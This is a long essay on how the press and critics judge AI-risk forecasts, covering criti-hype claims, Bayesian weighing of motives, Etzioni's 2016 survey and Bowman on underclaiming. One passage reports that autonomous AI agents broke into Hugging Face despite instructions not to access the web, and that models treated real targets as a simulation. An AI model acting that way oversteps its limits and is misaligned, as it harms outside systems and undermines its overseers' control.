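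Some critics also complain that talk of doom crowds out better subjects. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, says the press's obsession with it misdirects attention from the deadlier problem that American public-interest regulators no longer function. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, describes extinction as a story imposed by the AI industry. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the dangers to humanity in 2002, thirteen years before OpenAI was founded, though the industry may have put the idea on the front pages.

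### Salesmen or zealots?

The media critic Jeff Jarvis thinks reporters have missed the real story, which is what the heads of AI companies believe. He made this case in a September 2026 essay, *They're Covering the Wrong AI Story*, which Downes (2026) reviews under the same title. Jarvis complains that the news media "lap up the AI overlords' claims of suprahuman power" and treat self-serving executives as experts and even intellectuals. He wants reporters to investigate a cluster of philosophies that critics call TESCREAL. The acronym covers seven movements, including transhumanism, which hopes to improve human beings through technology, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. Downes found the essay overstated, crude and too long, "but it's not wrong".

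Jarvis's advice to investigate the executives' beliefs is good. Powerful people's ideas are news, and a reporter who prints a prediction of superintelligence leaves out something useful by not mentioning that the speaker has hoped for it since youth. Jarvis's remark that many of these executives left college early is a jibe with no bearing on whether they are right.

However, Jarvis's account doesn't fit easily with the theory that doom is marketing, because he calls the executives "zealots", and zealots believe what they preach. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* is closer to that theory. It treats the warnings as politics disguised as prediction, since the loudest prophets of superintelligence are building the systems they warn about. Readers have different reasons to be wary of salesmen and zealots. A salesman might change his story if the incentives changed, whereas a zealot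 would keep warning even if it ruined him, so a warning that costs him money would show only that he is sincere.

### The summer of 2026

*Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype* (Gebru and Bender, 2026), an essay published in MIT Technology Review in September 2026, applies the charge to particular events. It begins with Anthropic's claim in late April that its Claude Mythos model was better than most security experts at finding software flaws. OpenAI's models then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and similar admissions from Anthropic and Meta followed. Anthropic and OpenAI also each announced a mathematical breakthrough. Gebru and Bender write that the media reported all this breathlessly, and that much of the coverage simply repeated the companies' habit of describing software as if it were a person. They object especially to the phrase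 "rogue model" because it shifts the blame from the company to its product.

Hugging Face, the victim, gave the first detailed account of the intrusion. Gil (2026), in *We Used AI to Catch the First Confirmed AI Agent Breach*, reports that the company described an attack "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". It began with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the platform's data processing and let the attacker run code on one of its servers. Bode, in *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired*, quotes a later technical report in which Hugging Face described about two and a half days of activity inside its systems, consisting of thousands of small automated decisions. Bode objected to headlines about an AI that had "escaped confinement", but still called the event fascinating.

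According to InternetUA's Ukrainian summary of the essay (2026), Gebru and Bender cite security experts who thought the hacks had more to do with OpenAI's neglect of basic precautions than with models acting on their own. Later reporting supports the charge of negligence. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, writes that OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents, and blames the panic on observers who uncritically accepted the industry's story about the agents' power. Newport, in *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, calls the experiments reckless. MIT Technology Review's September 2026 article on the industry's "doomer turn" concludes that the problem was a badly trained model, not one that was too clever.

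The second half is less convincing. Negligence explains how the agents reached Hugging Face, but not how they broke in. Phillips writes that OpenAI had explicitly told them not to access the web. A written instruction can't block access, so OpenAI can be at fault for relying on one, but the agents still disobeyed it. There was also evidence of their ability beyond the companies' publicity. In *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry (2026) reports that expert assessments and hacking benchmarks had already led the group to expect that leading models could carry out this kind of attack.

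Anthropic's account of its own incidents has the same two parts. In "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026), the company says that a misconfiguration connected its models to the internet during tests, after testers had told them they were in a simulation. It also judged that the models behaved badly by discounting evidence that the systems they were attacking were real. A reporter could say that a company failed to confine its agents and that the agents then broke into someone else's computers. That would blame the company, as Gebru and Bender want, without making the software sound harmless.

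InternetUA reports the argument that experts impressed by OpenAI's announcement about its Astra model later found the results less novel than they first appeared. Some mathematicians accused the company of plagiarism. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University's Courant Institute suggested in a statement that OpenAI had borrowed other people's work without proper credit. Hundreds of mathematicians signed a joint statement warning that the industry has a commercial incentive to exaggerate. These complaints are serious, and a model's later proofs can't answer them because they concern who deserves credit for particular results.

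But the essay's account of what AI can do in mathematics was soon out of date. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in the subject. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper by Claude on the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether certain transformations of an infinite-dimensional space always map some smaller part of that space into itself. Claude built a counterexample, so the answer is no. "Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?", on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that a formal version of the argument passed computer proof checkers.

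Gebru and Bender had also pointed out that mathematics and programming are convenient subjects for training models, because a computer can check the answers. They are right, and this is a good reason not to assume that a model that proves theorems will be equally good at running a hospital. But checkable answers are also harder to exaggerate. A company can overstate a proof's importance or take too much credit for it, but it can't make a proof checker accept a false proof.

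### Wolves

Leigh Phillips, writing in the socialist magazine Jacobin, replies to fellow leftists who treat talk of AI risk as criti-hype. He quotes the author Richard Seymour, who called it "100 percent bullshit" and a public-relations game that technologists had played for more than a decade. Phillips understands the suspicion, because cryptocurrencies and Zuckerberg's metaverse came to little and many of the same people seemed to be promoting AI. Earlier predictions of doom had also failed, such as the fear that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole and swallow the earth.

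Phillips answers with the fable of the boy who cried wolf, arguing that false alarms make people slower to respond to a real wolf but don't show that wolves don't exist. It is therefore sensible to look for the wolf each time, and a theory about criti-hype can't replace looking, even if the theory is plausible.

Phillips then points to people who have raised the alarm but have no AI product to sell. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has warned of risks to the banking system. The British government's AI Security Institute has shifted its focus from ethical questions towards cyberattacks and catastrophic risks. Phillips also mentions independent academics and whistleblowers, and some people, like the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, have given up well-paid jobs to issue a warning. Bailey's concern about banks is not a warning of extinction, and Phillips doesn't claim it is.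 He argues that someone can doubt that AI will kill everyone and still think it much more dangerous than the critics of criti-hype allow.

*Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) made a similar appeal in The Nation, another magazine of the left. It urged readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. If warnings about AI worked only as advertising for AI companies, it would be strange for two magazines that want to restrain those companies to publish them. A defender of the criti-hype theory could reply that Phillips and Futrelle were fooled. But then the theory can explain any warning, whether it comes from a friend or an enemy of the industry, so it doesn't help distinguish true warnings from false ones.

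### "The AI Timelines Scam"

People argued about the motives behind AI forecasts well before ChatGPT. In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, published an essay called "The AI Timelines Scam". Taylor argued that several pressures push people towards short timelines, meaning estimates that AGI will arrive soon. Such estimates attract funding, for example, since few backers will pay for a machine that is a century away. She was also suspicious of people who said AGI was coming soon but that explaining why would be dangerous, since nobody can check reasons that are kept secret.

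In the comments, the blogger Scott Alexander objected that words like "scam" blurred the difference between fraud and honest but unconsciously biased reasoning. He said that most of the people he knew who expected AGI soon worked for nonprofits, so a story about greedy businesses didn't explain their views. He also argued that even if businesses were too optimistic, that was no evidence that AGI was far away.

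His most important objection was that there are similar biases on every side. Suppose someone called the Democratic Party a scam because its supporters had Democratic parents or had seen its campaign advertisements. All of that might be true, but the analysis would be worthless unless the critic also asked what biases lead people to support the Republican Party, and which side's biases are stronger.

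Taylor accepted that some pressures ran the other way, such as the pull of mainstream opinion, and said that one could model them alongside the rest. But she didn't think the two sides were equal, and said she could not have written an equally compelling essay for the opposite case. Her reply is fair up to a point, because opposing biases don't automatically cancel. But someone then has to estimate how large each one is, and neither Taylor nor Alexander did.

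Other commenters made the estimate look even harder. One argued that AI researchers leaned towards long timelines because those who had lived through earlier collapses in funding feared another and thought caution looked more scientific. Another pointed out that universities and think tanks also have a reason to call a technology dangerous, because frightened people need expert advice. This slightly weakens Phillips's list of disinterested witnesses, since an institute that studies AI risks matters more if those risks are large, even if it sells no AI products.

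Taylor had supported her case with researchers' Twitter replies to Gary Marcus. One of the researchers she quoted wrote that he agreed with much of the essay, including its claim that some people were using the prospect of AGI irresponsibly, but that she had taken his words slightly out of context. He added that Marcus criticised other people's exuberance but was himself fond of rosy talk about AGI in the fairly near future. Taylor apologised and added a note. She had no company to promote and no apparent wish to deceive anyone, so people can evidently misrepresent one another without a financial motive.

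Six years later, a commenter returned to the discussion and admitted having been far too pessimistic about AI's practical impact. The commenter wrote that the boosters, whatever their incentives, had been right in 2019 that people underrated the technology. Taylor may well also have been right about the pressures on the boosters.

### Putting numbers on a motive

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much a suspicious motive should count. Under the rule, evidence supports a claim to the extent that it is more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false.

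Suppose AI is very dangerous in 100 of 1,000 possible worlds, so the chance of danger before any warning is 10%. Suppose also that an AI company issues a warning in 90% of the dangerous worlds, because it can see the danger, and in 60% of the safe ones, because warnings impress investors. That makes 90 warnings in dangerous worlds and 540 in safe ones, so the chance of danger after a warning is 90 out of 630, or about 14%.

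So the critics are right that the warning is weak evidence, since it raises your estimate of the risk by only about four percentage points. The profit motive produces many false alarms, which makes a true alarm less informative but does not make it evidence of safety.

Now suppose that an employee resigns in protest, giving up a large salary. Few people would do this even if the danger were real, so say it happens in 20% of the dangerous worlds and 5% of the safe ones. That gives 20 resignations in dangerous worlds and 45 in safe ones, so the chance of danger rises to 20 out of 65, or about 31%. The resignation is rarer than the company's warning in both kinds of world, but it is stronger evidence because it is four times as likely where the danger is real, while the warning is only one and a half times as likely. A personal sacrifice raises this ratio by discouraging people who don't mean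 what they say.

Even after the resignation, the odds are more than two to one against danger. A reader who first put the chance of danger at 1% would raise it to only about 4%. Two readers can therefore agree about a witness's honesty and still disagree about the danger, because they started with different estimates.

If the company were equally likely to warn in dangerous and safe worlds, you would stay at 10% after hearing its warning. The warning would lower your estimate only if the company warned more often in safe worlds than in dangerous ones. That could happen, since a firm that knew its product was deadly might keep quiet, as tobacco companies did for decades. If it warned in only 30% of the dangerous worlds and still in 60% of the safe ones, a warning would cut the chance of danger to about 5%. Noema's complaint about executives who race to build what they claim to fear could support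 an argument like this, since people who truly expected a catastrophe might stop. The executives could answer that rivals would build it anyway. A critic who wants to treat warnings as evidence of safety has to make that argument, because showing that the warnings are profitable isn't enough.

Reporters are most likely to go wrong when several people give the same warning. Suppose five executives warn of danger, and the figures used for the company apply to each warning. If their judgements were independent, the chance of danger would rise from 10% to about 46%. But executives who share an incentive or follow one another aren't independent, so the last four warnings may add almost nothing to the first. When Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI down, MIT Technology Review asked whether they wanted to reduce the risk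 or to limit the damage to their own companies. An article that presented their agreement as separate pieces of evidence would have misled readers even if it quoted everyone accurately.

The same caution applies to the critics. Bender has written with both Gebru and Hanna, and Hanna directs research at the institute Gebru founded, so their judgments that AI is overhyped aren't independent. A book that calls AI a con also sells better if people believe the claim, though neither point shows that the critics are wrong.

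A speaker's motive should matter more the more the listener has to rely on the speaker's word. It matters a great deal when an executive says that an unreleased model is frighteningly capable, or when a forecaster won't reveal their reasons. In such cases, reporters should state the speaker's interest and look for someone who doesn't share it. Motive matters much less for the attack on Hugging Face, where the victim had its own evidence, and hardly at all for a proof that anyone with the right software can check.

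## The counter-charge: critics who dismiss forecasters without naming an argument

Many critics dismiss forecasts about AI without saying what is wrong with them. Asterisk's *Why Worry?* lists some of the words they use for warnings about AI, such as "hysteria", "alarmism" and "science fiction". A reader who hears only such a label has nothing to check. *Why Worry?* also grants that the critics have sensible concerns, including whether to trust people whose careers depend on AI. But showing that a forecaster stands to gain from a forecast doesn't show what is wrong with it.

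Some of Lipton's readers accused him of dismissing forecasters too vaguely in the comments on Approximately Correct. His post had called the Singularity "a quasi-religious event with no reliable definition or connection to science". One commenter disliked Kurzweil's version of the idea but took Eliezer Yudkowsky's seriously, and wanted to read informed criticism of it but said there was none to be found because critics "smear them all together into the same sludge". Another reader told Lipton "you haven't said anything yet", and a third thought he might be right but noted that "no quantitative analysis is provided".

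That last remark was a little harsh. Lipton had presented the post as an outline, and some readers thought it fair to wait for the rest. He was also mainly criticising the press, and a critic of reporters doesn't owe Kurzweil a refutation. But he had already given his verdict on the Singularity without arguing for it.

### Three singularities

The disappointed commenter quoted "Three Major Singularity Schools", Yudkowsky's 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog. He argued that people were using the word "singularity" for three theories, each with a modest core and a much bolder version.

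The core claim of Kurzweil's theory of Accelerating Change is that technology helps people build more technology, so change speeds up. In the strong version, progress follows smooth curves, which lets people predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive.

The Event Horizon view comes from Vernor Vinge, who coined the term "Singularity". Its core claim is that minds smarter than ours would make the future stranger than most science fiction. The strong version holds that nobody can predict anything about that future. To know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, you would have to play chess as well as it does.

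The Intelligence Explosion is the theory of I. J. Good and Yudkowsky himself. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence would help produce more technology like it. In the strong version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and progress runs away like a nuclear chain reaction.

A critic can attack that last claim with arithmetic. If each improvement leads to 0.9 others on average, a single improvement produces about ten in total and the process dies out. If each leads to 1.1 others, the fiftieth round alone contains about 117 improvements. A critic who showed that improvements get harder to find fast enough to keep the average below one would refute the strong version of the claim.

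Yudkowsky observed that the three core claims support one another, while their strong versions conflict. For example, a forecaster might extend today's trend in computing power to 2099, past the arrival of machines smarter than people. Vinge's followers would reply that nobody can predict that far ahead, and Good's followers that progress would by then have far outpaced the trend.

Yudkowsky also described a fourth meaning, "Apocalyptism", which he attributed to people who had read a blog post about a newspaper article. In this version some crazy nerds expect an unspecified huge event, and the whole thing is "geek religion". Lipton's phrases fit different theories:

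| Lipton's phrase | What it fits |
|---|---|
| "prophesied for the coming century" | Accelerating Change, whose strong version offers dates |
| "unfalsifiable", said of many futurist ideas | The strong Event Horizon, since no outcome can contradict someone who predicts nothing |
| "no reliable definition" | The word "Singularity", though each theory defines its own use of it |
| "quasi-religious" | Apocalyptism, the caricature |

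Two of these complaints are hard to reconcile, because a prophecy with a date can be proved wrong and so isn't unfalsifiable. None of them gives a reason to doubt the Intelligence Explosion, the theory the commenter wanted to see criticised. In Lipton's defence, Yudkowsky distinguished between the theories as an advocate of one of them, and the people who kept asking Lipton about the Singularity had probably never done so.

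Elsewhere in the comments, specific objections led to a more productive exchange. One reader had written that technological capability was growing on a "double exponential". Someone replied that technology is not a quantity, so the sentence meant nothing. The first commenter answered that the quantity was calculations per second per dollar, and that it followed the formula W = W₀ exp(C₁ exp(C₂t)), in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. Another reader then asked why the data behind the formula stopped in 1998, and pointed out that the speed of a single chain of calculations had stopped improving. Within a few comments, the dispute had moved from whether the idea was nonsense to which measure of computer performance to extrapolate.

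### Etzioni's survey

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, published "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity" in MIT Technology Review. He was responding to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and, unlike most critics, he named his opponent and collected data.

AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that the American Association for AI, on Etzioni's behalf, asked 193 of its fellows a single question about when "we will achieve" superintelligence. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Eighty fellows answered. None chose the next 10 years, 6 chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years and 20 chose never.

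Etzioni described anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", which let him count 74 of the 80 fellows as not considering superintelligence a threat. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* reported his findings and answered its headline with "Not much".

But nobody had asked the fellows whether they saw a threat. A fellow who expected superintelligence in 2050 and thought it would probably kill everyone would have ticked the same box, "more than 25 years", as one who expected it in 2050 and thought it would cure cancer. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had warned publicly about the danger, did tick that box.

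Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in the same magazine, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked whether we should also ignore catastrophic climate change if most experts expect it more than 25 years from now. They added that Etzioni could just as easily have written that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. They also quoted Bostrom's statement that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near, so Etzioni had named Bostrom but rebutted a claim he hadn't made.

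Dafoe and Russell also pointed out that Bostrom had asked experts about danger. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013, including the 100 most-cited AI researchers. They told respondents to assume that machines will someday do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and to divide 100% among five possible effects on humanity. On average, the most-cited researchers gave 60% to good outcomes, 19% to a roughly neutral one, 13% to "on balance bad" and 8% to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

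This is the right question, but the answers are weaker evidence than Dafoe and Russell made them sound. They wrote that more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad effect. Only 29 of the 100 researchers responded, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people. Etzioni's survey had more respondents and a higher response rate. Researchers who found the subject silly may also have been more likely to ignore Müller and Bostrom's email.

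The same survey supports a better criticism of Bostrom than Etzioni's headline. Müller and Bostrom's summary puts the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at "about one in three". But 115 of their 170 responses came from people who had attended conferences the two had organised. Among the most-cited researchers, the figure was 21%. A critic could have accurately written that leading researchers were noticeably less worried than Bostrom's summary suggested.

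Etzioni responded by apologising for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He also told Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about over 50 or 100 years but was not an urgent problem. That position is respectable and his survey gives it some support, but it is much weaker than the claim that experts see no threat.

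Dafoe and Russell's reply also has a weak spot. They recalled that Lord Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an eminent scientist can be badly wrong. But it would count against Etzioni only if such errors were typical when eminent scientists dismiss a technology, and one famous case can't show that.

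Researchers still make Etzioni's mistake in other forms. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers "Our survey suggests not", but the survey asked more than 4,000 researchers what worries them most about AI. Someone who worries most about fraud may still think AI has a 10% chance of wiping us out.

### Baum on doubt as a tool

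Dafoe and Russell corrected Etzioni within about six weeks. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, doubts that corrections like this do much good. In *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), he draws on psychological research showing that false beliefs are hard to dislodge, so he puts more weight on stopping misinformation before it spreads. If he is right, a long reply about survey design was unlikely to change the mind of a reader who remembered "Not much" from BioEdge.

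In a companion paper, *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), Baum regards much of the existing doubt about superintelligence as honest debate, but thinks people could also use doubt for political ends. Suppose a government proposes that AI companies pay for expensive safety tests. A company could argue that the tests won't work, but it would then need evidence. It could instead pay for articles that call the danger a fantasy. Vague dismissal suits this purpose because an article that makes no definite claim can't be proven wrong.

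This is a warning about what could happen, with no measure of how often it has. Noema instead interprets the warnings as political, but it at least cites a result, which is that regulators in the United States, Britain and the European Union have turned their attention to speculative future systems.

Baum's preference for prevention raises a harder problem, because someone has to decide what counts as misinformation. Lipton was also fighting misinformation about AI, but he thought the press gave futurists too much room, so he and Baum might disagree about which articles to keep out of the press. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, goes further than Baum and suggests ways to reduce doubt among AI researchers. That would be good only if their doubts are mistaken, and a study of why people doubt can't establish that.

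Editors can prevent some errors without knowing whether superintelligence is coming. They can check what question a survey's respondents were answering, and whether Bostrom wrote what a critic says he wrote. Either check would have caught the error in Etzioni's headline.

### Alexander on Acemoglu

In July 2021 the economist Daron Acemoglu wrote *The AI we should fear is already here* for the Washington Post (Acemoglu, 2021). He named several people who had warned about superintelligence, including Stephen Hawking and Stuart Russell, and then turned to the harm that AI was already doing. Employers were replacing workers with it, China was using it to watch the Uyghurs, and American courts were using it in bail decisions. He ended by advising readers to "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence".

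Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, with *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* He summarised Acemoglu's article as arguing that some people say AI might be dangerous in the future, but AI is dangerous now, so it can't be dangerous in the future. He compared this to arguing that climate change already causes wildfires, so nobody needs to worry about famine in 2100.

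Alexander is right that present harm is no evidence against future harm. However, Acemoglu never wrote that superintelligence couldn't be dangerous. A fairer version of his argument would go like this:

1. AGI is a long way off, because today's AI has nothing close to true reasoning.
2. AI is already doing serious harm.
3. Worry about AGI draws attention away from that harm.
4. So people should stop worrying about AGI.

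This argument is much better than the one Alexander mocked, but Acemoglu supported only the second step at any length. He asserted the first in a few sentences and left the third unstated, though it isn't obvious. In Astral Codex Ten's *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*, Alexander points out that worrying about one thing can also make people worry more about another. People who become concerned about police brutality, for example, probably become more concerned about police who fabricate evidence. He thinks the two AI worries naturally support each other, since methods for finding out how a parole algorithm reaches its decisions might also help reveal whether an AGI is hiding its goals.

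Alexander's best criticism concerns jobs, which Acemoglu had called perhaps the most ominous effect of AI. Acemoglu cited a finding from his own research that firms cut their hiring by about 1% when they increase their use of AI by 1%. Alexander looked up the paper and found that Acemoglu and his co-authors had also reported "no discernible relationship" between exposure to AI and employment or wages across whole occupations or industries. Both findings can be true. If one firm hires ten fewer clerks because of AI and its rivals hire ten more, hiring falls at that firm but the total number of clerks stays the same. So Acemoglu had generalised from individual firms to the labour market without evidence for that step. Alexander's criticism is specific enough that a reader can check every part of it and Acemoglu could have answered it.

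Elsewhere Alexander did what he was complaining about. He wrote that "every single other person" who covers AI for the popular media makes the same bad inference. He wished that Steven Pinker and Ted Chiang would stop writing such articles too, but quoted neither of them. He also guessed that Acemoglu didn't care about superintelligence and had mentioned it to attract readers. Forecasters resent it when critics make this kind of guess about their motives.

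Acemoglu's position has since shifted. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (October 2025) reported that hundreds of public figures had signed a Future of Life Institute statement. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, lists Acemoglu among the signatories. Someone who thinks superintelligence is far off could still sign, but signing is hard to reconcile with telling people to stop worrying about it.

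By August 2026 Acemoglu was making the counter-charge. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, that you need "your head in the sand" to think AI is a stochastic parrot. He complained of people on the left who "will refuse any argument that says AI has capabilities". He is still sceptical about AGI, but he gives specific reasons. Fortune (2026) reported in June that he doubts AGI is close because current models can't read a room or make non-obvious connections between fields. Someone who disagrees can try to build a test of either ability.

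### Underclaiming

Acemoglu's 2021 article had also described AI as "not even that good" at understanding language. Samuel Bowman, a researcher at New York University, worked on natural language processing, the study of programs that handle human language. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) argued that researchers in his field who wanted to avoid hype were overcorrecting and describing AI systems as weaker than the evidence showed. He still thought hype was real, and suspected it was worst in company publicity and the media, giving a headline about the Facebook bots as an example.

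His clearest case begins with a good experiment from 2017, in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang studied programs that answer questions about a short passage. They wrote an algorithm that altered the passages in ways that fooled the programs but not people. For example, a passage might say that a town's bridge opened in 1932, and someone might add a sentence about a tunnel elsewhere that opened in 1957. A person asked when the bridge opened would still answer 1932, but a program that only looks for a nearby date might answer 1957.

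The best program that Jia and Liang tested in 2017 scored 81 out of 100 on the original passages and 39 on the harder of two altered sets. Researchers were right to lower their expectations, but a program from 2018 scored 64 on the same altered set and one from 2019 scored 69, so the shortfall from a perfect score had halved in two years. Other researchers went on citing the 2017 result as though it were still current. Bowman quotes an award-winning 2020 paper by Tal Linzen that used the result to support a claim about "current deep learning systems".

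Linzen's claim had some basis. The 2019 program scored 89 on the original passages, so the alterations still lowered its score by 20 points. Bowman also admits that he knew of no results from the best models of 2021, so he was partly relying on a trend. But his numbers do show that the weakness was shrinking fast, which a reader of Linzen's sentence would not have known.

Bowman thought delay was making this mistake common. He randomly picked ten papers analysing large language models from a 2021 conference. None examined a model released after the summer of 2019, and five looked only at BERT, a Google model from 2018. The median gap between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years, and a similar check of a later conference found a gap of two years. Ten papers is a small sample, but a delay that long matters. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than guessing,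 while a newer model of very similar design got 96% right. Anyone who compared the newest successes with the newest published failures would be looking at different generations of AI.

Researchers also often build tests from questions that a particular model has already got wrong, which makes failure certain. If a student answered 95 of 100 questions correctly and the teacher made a new exam from the other five, the student would be expected to score zero, and so might a classmate with similar habits. The exam could help show what the student still has to learn, but the mark would be almost useless for judging how much the student knows. Bowman found several papers that cited scores of this kind as plain measurements of ability. He also criticised the paper that introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots", which used results from filtered test data to argue that language models understand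 nothing.

Bowman takes more care with Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's argument that a program trained only on text cannot learn meaning. He accepts it if "meaning" is the relation between words and the world outside language. But like the description of chatbots as autocomplete, the argument can't be used to predict how well a program will perform, since even a program that translated flawlessly would lack meaning in that sense. Later authors still cited it as a basis for such predictions.

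Bowman expected understating AI's abilities to cause two kinds of harm outside universities. First, researchers would lose credibility. Suppose a company uses a program to sort job applications, and its managers like the candidates it picks. A researcher tells them that the program doesn't understand language. They have watched it work, so they stop listening, and they ignore the researcher's next warning, that it discriminates against women. Second, if experts keep insisting that AI can't do much, governments and researchers won't prepare for systems that can. Bowman thought the result could be catastrophic in the worst case.

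Both predictions are plausible, but Bowman argued for them without citing documented cases. A manager who hears that a program is brilliant may also trust it too much, and Bowman agrees that overclaiming leads to reckless use. It is therefore best to describe systems accurately, since nobody can know in advance which error a given manager will make.

### What the critics can say for themselves

One good answer from critics of the forecasters is that some forecasts contain nothing specific to rebut. A futurist who says only that life after the Singularity will be unimaginable gives them no step in an argument to fault. But a critic can still quote the sentence and say what it lacks, such as a date or an outcome that would count against it.

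A critic can argue precisely that a claim is meaningless. The writer Kevin Kelly objected that "smarter than humans" doesn't mean anything because intelligence has many dimensions. Kelly gave a reason, so Stuart Russell could reply to it in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. Russell noted that chimpanzees seem to outdo people on some tests of short-term memory, which is one dimension of intelligence. By Kelly's reasoning, humans are not smarter than chimpanzees, which Russell called "cold comfort to the chimpanzees".

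Critics also say that forecasters bear the burden of proof. One of Lipton's commenters wanted "a roadmap of advances" instead of graphs, and another replied that demanding facts about the future means demanding clairvoyance. Nobody can prove a forecast in advance, but it is fair to ask for the reasons behind it. A critic who finds those reasons inadequate can call the forecast unsupported without offering evidence for the opposite view. But a claim that the event won't happen is also a forecast and needs its own reasons. Acemoglu's advice to stop worrying depended on such a forecast.

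A futurist can make ten predictions in the time it takes a careful reader to check one, so critics can't answer every claim and don't need to. They can pick the best-known claim, or the strongest, and say which one they picked.

Bowman himself gave innocent explanations for much of the underclaiming. Careful analysis takes time, and researchers often study an older model to confirm earlier findings before adding new ones. The field had also repeatedly seen impressive scores followed by embarrassing failures, so he thought it rational to treat the next impressive score with extreme scepticism. A professor who underrates current AI therefore misinforms readers, but may have no grudge against the technology or the people who make forecasts about it.

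### What a specific critique contains

A specific critique states who made a claim, what it was and when they made it, then identifies the step in the argument that fails and gives the evidence against it. The date matters because a statement about AI can be true in one year and false two years later. Lipton named Kurzweil but none of his claims. Etzioni supplied nearly all of these elements but applied them to the wrong claim. Acemoglu named the people who had given warnings but didn't say where their reasoning went wrong.

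Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at the company Hugging Face, came much closer to naming an argument. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports her objection that the organisers of a later survey of AI researchers drew their sample from leading AI conferences but left out FAccT and AIES, two AI ethics conferences. Her objection identifies a specific survey and a possible source of bias, but someone would still have to show that researchers at those conferences answer differently.

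Bowman suggests that critics who claim an AI system has failed at something should also say what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best current ones, and whether somebody designed the test to trick it. He doesn't ask the same of people who report successes, because developers routinely repeat those tests on each new model, whereas old failures tend to go unchecked.

Lipton's remark about the Singularity can be rewritten to meet this standard. A commenter defending Kurzweil had quoted a suitable claim from Kurzweil's 2005 book, and the version below uses only what Lipton could have known in March 2017.

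In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil wrote that Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, would run out before 2020. He predicted that three-dimensional molecular computing would then keep computing power growing exponentially. He reasoned that a new technology had taken over each time before, as when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. But the fact that a successor was ready each time before doesn't show that one will be ready next time. 2020 is less than three years away, and nobody is selling a molecular computer.

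The new version is a much narrower criticism than "quasi-religious". It doesn't address the Event Horizon or the Intelligence Explosion, or show that the Singularity won't happen, but it can be checked against later events. Kurzweil turned out to be wrong about silicon's successor, since the AI systems of 2026 still run on silicon chips. He could reply that the growth in computing power always mattered more than the material, and the two sides would then have to check how much computing a dollar buys.

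## The opposite complaint: a press that underrates AI

Bowman complained that researchers understate what AI systems can do, and others say reporters do the same. In December 2024 Nieman Lab, a Harvard site about the future of news, published *The media reckons with AGI*, an appeal to newsrooms by Shakeel Hashim. Hashim was grants director at the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that funds reporting on AI. He wrote that if you mention AGI to most journalists "you'll get an eyeroll and a scoff", because they think AGI is a marketing stunt.

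Hashim feared that journalists were repeating a mistake they had made with climate change. The NASA scientist James Hansen warned the US Senate about global warming in 1988, and in Hashim's view reporters then failed for decades to take the science seriously. He wanted newsrooms to put far more reporters on AI, investigate how police and armies might use it, and stop treating talk of AGI as marketing.

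Hashim's main evidence was that people inside the companies mean what they say. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, had told the Senate that AGI was "an entirely serious goal". This is a good answer to reporters who think the executives are pretending, but not to those who think the executives are mistaken, which Hashim admitted was possible. The comparison with Hansen is also generous, because climate scientists had a physical theory and temperature records to check it against, while nobody in 2024 had a comparable theory of when AGI would arrive. Like Lipton, who called most AI coverage rubbish, Hashim didn't count any stories.

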